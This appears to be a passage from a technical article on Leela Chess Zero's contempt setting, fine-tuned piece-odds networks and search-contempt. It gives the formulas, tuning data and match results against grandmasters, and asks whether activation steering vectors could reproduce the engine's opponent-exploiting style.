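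Unused ability helps only if the change favors stronger moves. Badanin's own network, also trained on human games, accepts a written description of a playing style. When the description called for attacking the king at all costs and sacrificing material, the network played about 150 Elo points worse against Stockfish than with no description. The description changes the network's input, not its activations, but the result shows that a network with plenty of room to improve can still lose strength when pushed toward a style.

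## Leela's contempt setting and games at piece odds against humans

A written instruction to attack at all costs made Badanin's chess network weaker. Leela Chess Zero's contempt setting also makes the engine seek complications, but it greatly improves Leela's score against weaker opponents. Contempt changes the evaluations that guide Leela's search. Since 2024, volunteers have also retrained the network's weights on games against simulated humans. Neither change intervenes on activations, but together they provide by far the most evidence on what a strong engine gains by treating its opponent as fallible. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by 6 December 2025 the project's bots had played over a million games on Lichess at odds, meaning that Leela started with less material than its opponent.

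### Two drawing moves with different prospects

Suppose Leela can choose between two moves that both keep a draw. After the quiet move, a human opponent makes a losing mistake 4% of the time. After the sharp move, only one reply holds the draw, and the human misses it 30% of the time. The quiet move scores 0.52 on average and the sharp one 0.65. A perfect opponent draws either way, so these are equal-value choices, and playing the sharp move does not lower Leela's worst-case result.

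In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps tune the odds bots, applies the same reasoning to lost positions. He discusses a choice between giving up a rook and allowing a checkmate that starts with a hidden sacrifice. Both lose against perfect play, but even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

An engine that predicts only an average score can't tell a move that leads to a certain draw from one that gives equal chances of winning and losing, because both score 0.5. Since 2019, Leela's network has predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) contrasts two drawn games from a computer championship, one of which was a dead draw from early on.

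### How contempt changes the evaluations

The Leela Chess Zero project introduced its contempt setting in 2023 and describes it in *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*. The user enters a rating for Leela and an assumed advantage over the opponent. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of asking for opening ideas against someone rated 400 points lower.

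The calculation treats the outcome of a game as a random number with center μ and spread s. Leela wins if the number is above 1, loses if it is below −1 and draws otherwise. With a logistic distribution, the probabilities of winning and losing are

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s)) and L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

Solving these for the spread gives

s = 2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]

Contempt then moves the center in Leela's favor:

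new μ = μ + Δ · s²

Here Δ grows with the assumed rating gap. Leela recalculates W and L from the new center, and the search uses the result in place of the original prediction. (The engine can also rescale s to represent more or less accurate players, which the example below leaves out.)

The factor s² makes the adjustment large in positions where either side could win and tiny in dead draws. Take Δ = 0.3 and two moves that the network scores equally:

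| | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss from the network | 5% / 90% / 5% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| s² | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Win / draw / loss with contempt | 5.5% / 90.0% / 4.5% | 37.9% / 39.0% / 23.1% |
| Average score with contempt | 50.5% | 57.4% |

Contempt can make Leela choose a move that is worse against an equal opponent, not just break ties. With the same Δ and spread, Leela would prefer the sharp move as long as it scored above about 43% against an equal opponent. A single decision can therefore give up almost seven percentage points if the opponent turns out to be just as strong.

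ChessEngineLab, in *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, measures sharpness with s², a formula learned from a Leela developer. Two positions that Stockfish evaluates at about −0.5 have sharpness values of 1.8 and 0.14, so contempt would move μ about 13 times as far in the first. In that position, from a 2021 game between Caruana and Vachier-Lagrave, White is a piece and three pawns down, but Black has serious trouble developing. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, connects the formula to an older model of chess results, and a reply in the same thread shows that the simpler W·L/D ranks positions in the same order.

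The contempt setting does not change the policy output, so Leela needs to search at least 10,000 positions before contempt reliably changes its choice of move. The setting also does not make Leela play like someone with the rating the user enters, because the search still finds tactics far beyond that level.

### Too little contempt and too much

The best contempt setting, like the strength of a steering vector, has to be found by experiment. In *LeelaKnightOdds*, Giorgio tested different settings by having Leela play without one of its knights against a weakened version of the engine Komodo. Leela searched 1,000 positions per move and played 100 games at each setting.

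| Contempt, in rating points | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 74 | 20% |
| 50 | 18 | 10 | 72 | 23% |
| 100 | 23 | 15 | 62 | 30.5% |
| 150 | 28 | 14 | 58 | 35% |
| 200 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 42.5% |
| 250 | 39 | 7 | 54 | 42.5% |
| 300 | 25 | 7 | 68 | 28.5% |

Raising contempt from 0 to 200 added about 190 Elo points with the same network and amount of search. The standard errors are four or five percentage points, so this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop at 300 is less certain. Another Leela network did best with contempt between 300 and 450 and gained only about half as many percentage points, so a good setting for one network may be a poor one for another.

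The right setting also depends on the level of play. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the same rating gap has less effect when both assumed ratings are high. In the first release, the conversion from ratings was inaccurate for players below about 2800. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, users had to enter 2750 and 2550. Entering the true ratings produced much more contempt than intended.

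### From a setting to specialised networks

In November 2023, Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* announced a public bot that starts without a knight. The bot used an ordinary Leela network, with contempt set as if a 3300-rated player faced a 2800-rated one. Kaufman recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project relied on contempt alone for its first year.

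This worked less well with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. The networks seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishop were still on the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that its absence created. Games that start with a full set of pieces rarely lead to such positions, so the networks had little training on them. Contempt only rescales the network's predictions, so it can't correct for weaknesses that those predictions don't take into account.

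The remedy was fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new data. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how volunteers generated knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that the odds networks were trained on about 200,000 games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero.

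Fine-tuning taught the network how to play with pieces missing. The network also learned from experience which positions human-like players mishandle, instead of relying on a general rule about sharp positions. The fine-tuned network no longer needed contempt to find difficult positions, and it chose reasonable moves with much less search.

The result is closer to a best response to the average strong human than to a restricted Nash response, since the published description of the training includes no limit on exploitability. It can also be narrow, as the odds network trained on games where White was the stronger side, and the bot needs a special version of the program that swaps the colors to give odds as Black.

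### Why deeper search made the bots weaker

Ordinary search limited what the bots could gain from an opponent's mistakes. On the opponent's turns, the search gradually concentrates on the best replies it has found, so the longer it runs, the stronger the opponent it assumes. At queen odds, a strong enough opponent wins against any move, so with enough search Leela rates its best traps no higher than its other moves.

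Joshi's remedy, search-contempt, changes only how the search treats the opponent's moves. Once the search has visited a position with the opponent to move a set number of times, it freezes each reply's share of those visits and picks later replies at random in the same proportions. For example, if the limit is five visits and one reply has received three and another two, the search picks the first reply 60% of the time from then on, even if further analysis shows that it loses. Leela's own moves still benefit fully from deeper search.

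Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the bots had to stop at about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. In February, Kaufman (2025) announced in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that all four standard bots had switched to the new method. Joshi reports that the bots gained about 150 rating points against humans online.

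This is some of the clearest evidence that an accurate model of the opponent matters. Within each row of the table, the amount of search is the same and only the assumption about the opponent's replies differs. Joshi gives no margins of error, but a difference of 57 percentage points at 20,000 positions is unlikely to be chance in a test of any reasonable size.

### Matches against grandmasters

Sadler reports that David Navara, a strong grandmaster, beat Leela's knight-odds bot 7–3 in March 2024, before the bot was fine-tuned, although it ran on unusually powerful hardware. Later that year, the fine-tuned network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An earlier odds engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

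In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, drew a match at queen odds in bullet, where each player has about a minute. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost at knight and rook odds in blitz. The table below lists these results with two larger collections of games and one from 2026. "3+2" means three minutes per player plus two seconds per move.

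| Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | Knight | 5+3 planned | 3–7 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Jerusalem players, 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

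The last row comes from a public challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The bot started without its queen, and its opponent started without the queenside knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed. Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded after losing on the first day. The runner-up scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. Kaufman opened a second challenge in March 2026, with the bot missing both knights.

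Leela's improvement between its games against Navara and Lenderman can't all be credited to fine-tuning, because the opponents, hardware and time controls differed. The longer time control should have helped Lenderman, though.

Casual games may exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Lichess results, suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller advantage once they start winning consistently, while losing players carry on. Humans may also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. These problems affect the Jerusalem games much less, since those games offered prize money for wins and draws and had safeguards against cheating.

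### What more thinking time does

At rook odds in blitz, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against top grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. In the Jerusalem event, which used classical time controls, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so nearly all the extra time in Jerusalem went to the humans.

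The two performances differ by about 590 points. Leela Chess Zero compares this with a usual gap of about 500 between blitz and classical play, and suggests that piece odds make extra time more valuable. But the players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's performance look too low. Against the titled players there, Leela performed at 2417, about 490 points below its blitz level. Extra time clearly helps the human a lot, but these results are weak evidence that it helps more at piece odds than in normal chess.

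In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them presumably played at three minutes with no added time. Its performance rating was more than 100 points lower in games with one second added per move. Defeating the bot took over 70 moves on average, so the added second gave a player more than an extra minute. Practice may explain part of the change, since most of the slower games came after players had gained experience with the bot.

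The humans needed the time because one serious mistake could cancel the advantage of the extra rook. In Jerusalem, nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. (Lichess calculates accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's evaluations.) Leela usually complicated the position repeatedly, reducing its disadvantage until the opponent made a larger error.

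Leela Chess Zero estimates that an evenly matched opponent at rook odds would be rated about 2400 in classical chess. In blitz, the performance rating suggests about 2900. A good player with plenty of time therefore reduces Leela's gain about as much as an elite player with three minutes. The gain shrinks further as the opponent approaches perfect play, and a perfect opponent would win every game at rook odds no matter how Leela evaluated its moves.

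### What contempt costs against an equal opponent

Contempt cannot worsen Leela's worst-case result when the starting position is a forced loss, as it almost certainly is without a rook. The game value for Leela is then a loss, so every strategy, including one that sets traps, has an exploitability of zero. Traps become risky again once the human has made enough mistakes for Leela to reach a drawn position. The developers have since made the bots search more positions when the game is no longer objectively lost, which should help them hold the draw.

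In ordinary chess, Leela starts from a position it can draw, so a bad move could turn a draw into a loss. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows the bot retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, which keeps the game complicated but worsens its position. It argues that an opponent of Leela's own strength would probably exploit the retreat.

Joshi gives a more precise example from ordinary chess. In a balanced position, ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the balance, while search-contempt, with a limit of five visits for the opponent, pushed a pawn. The network evaluated the position after the pawn move as even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true value was about −0.82, close to a forced loss. An opponent who misjudges the position in the same way might not punish the pawn move, but a deeper search would.

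When Leela played itself with ordinary search and little randomness, only about 5% of games had a winner. With search-contempt and a limit of five, at least half did. Joshi attributes this to weaker play on both sides, but the result doesn't show how many points a contemptuous engine would lose to a normal one. In a separate match, search-contempt beat ordinary search by 70 Elo points, but the ordinary engine chose its moves with a lot of added randomness to create varied training games. The match therefore compares two ways of producing variety and doesn't measure how much contempt weakens an engine.

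No published match appears to measure directly how many points contempt loses against an equal opponent. The best indirect evidence is that Leela Chess Zero's developers set contempt to 0 for a championship final against Stockfish. A useful experiment would repeat Giorgio's series in normal chess, with Leela playing both a weaker engine and a copy of itself without contempt at each setting. It would show how many points Leela loses against the equal opponent for each point it gains against the weaker one.

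### How much of this a steering vector could copy

Contempt, like the strength of a steering vector, is controlled by one number, so the gain of about 190 Elo points in Giorgio's test didn't require a detailed model of the opponent. But Leela recalculates the effect of contempt in every position that its search evaluates. The effect is almost nothing in a dead draw and large in a sharp position, and the search combines these effects across many possible continuations. A fixed steering vector isn't guaranteed to have a larger effect where the opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

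A vector would also have to distinguish between the players, because Leela's network evaluates each position for whoever is to move. A vector that makes the player to move more optimistic would favor Leela on its own turns and the opponent on theirs. Contempt avoids this by reversing its adjustment on the opponent's turns. Evaluations can become confusing when a bonus goes to whichever player is to move, as happened with an older version of contempt in Stockfish. In 2018, Uski noticed in *New Stockfish contempt* that the engine evaluated Black as slightly better after White's most common first move.

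A steering vector might still be able to imitate contempt. One could calculate the contempt-adjusted win, draw and loss probabilities for many positions, then fit a vector that brings the network's own predictions as close as possible to these. The vector would switch sign on the opponent's turns, and it would have to be added before the network splits into its policy and value outputs. If it reproduced the adjustments on new positions, search with the steered network should produce much the same style of play as contempt does. The fit would probably fail if sharp and quiet positions needed very different changes to the activations.

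A steering vector is more useful when the agent has no time to search. Contempt doesn't affect the policy output, so it cannot help an agent that plays its most probable move without searching. A vector could shift that agent toward complicated moves with almost no extra compute, but the agent would have no way to check whether those moves lose by force. The vector would be safest to use in positions where several moves have nearly equal value, or in positions that are already lost.

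The vector's strength would need tuning against opponents like those the agent will face, at the same time control. A setting that works against grandmasters in three-minute games could be too strong when the same players have 90 minutes. Even when well tuned, a single vector is unlikely to capture everything that fine-tuning added. Adding the same vector in every position might make the agent tend to avoid exchanges, but which pawns are weak without a bishop depends on the position.
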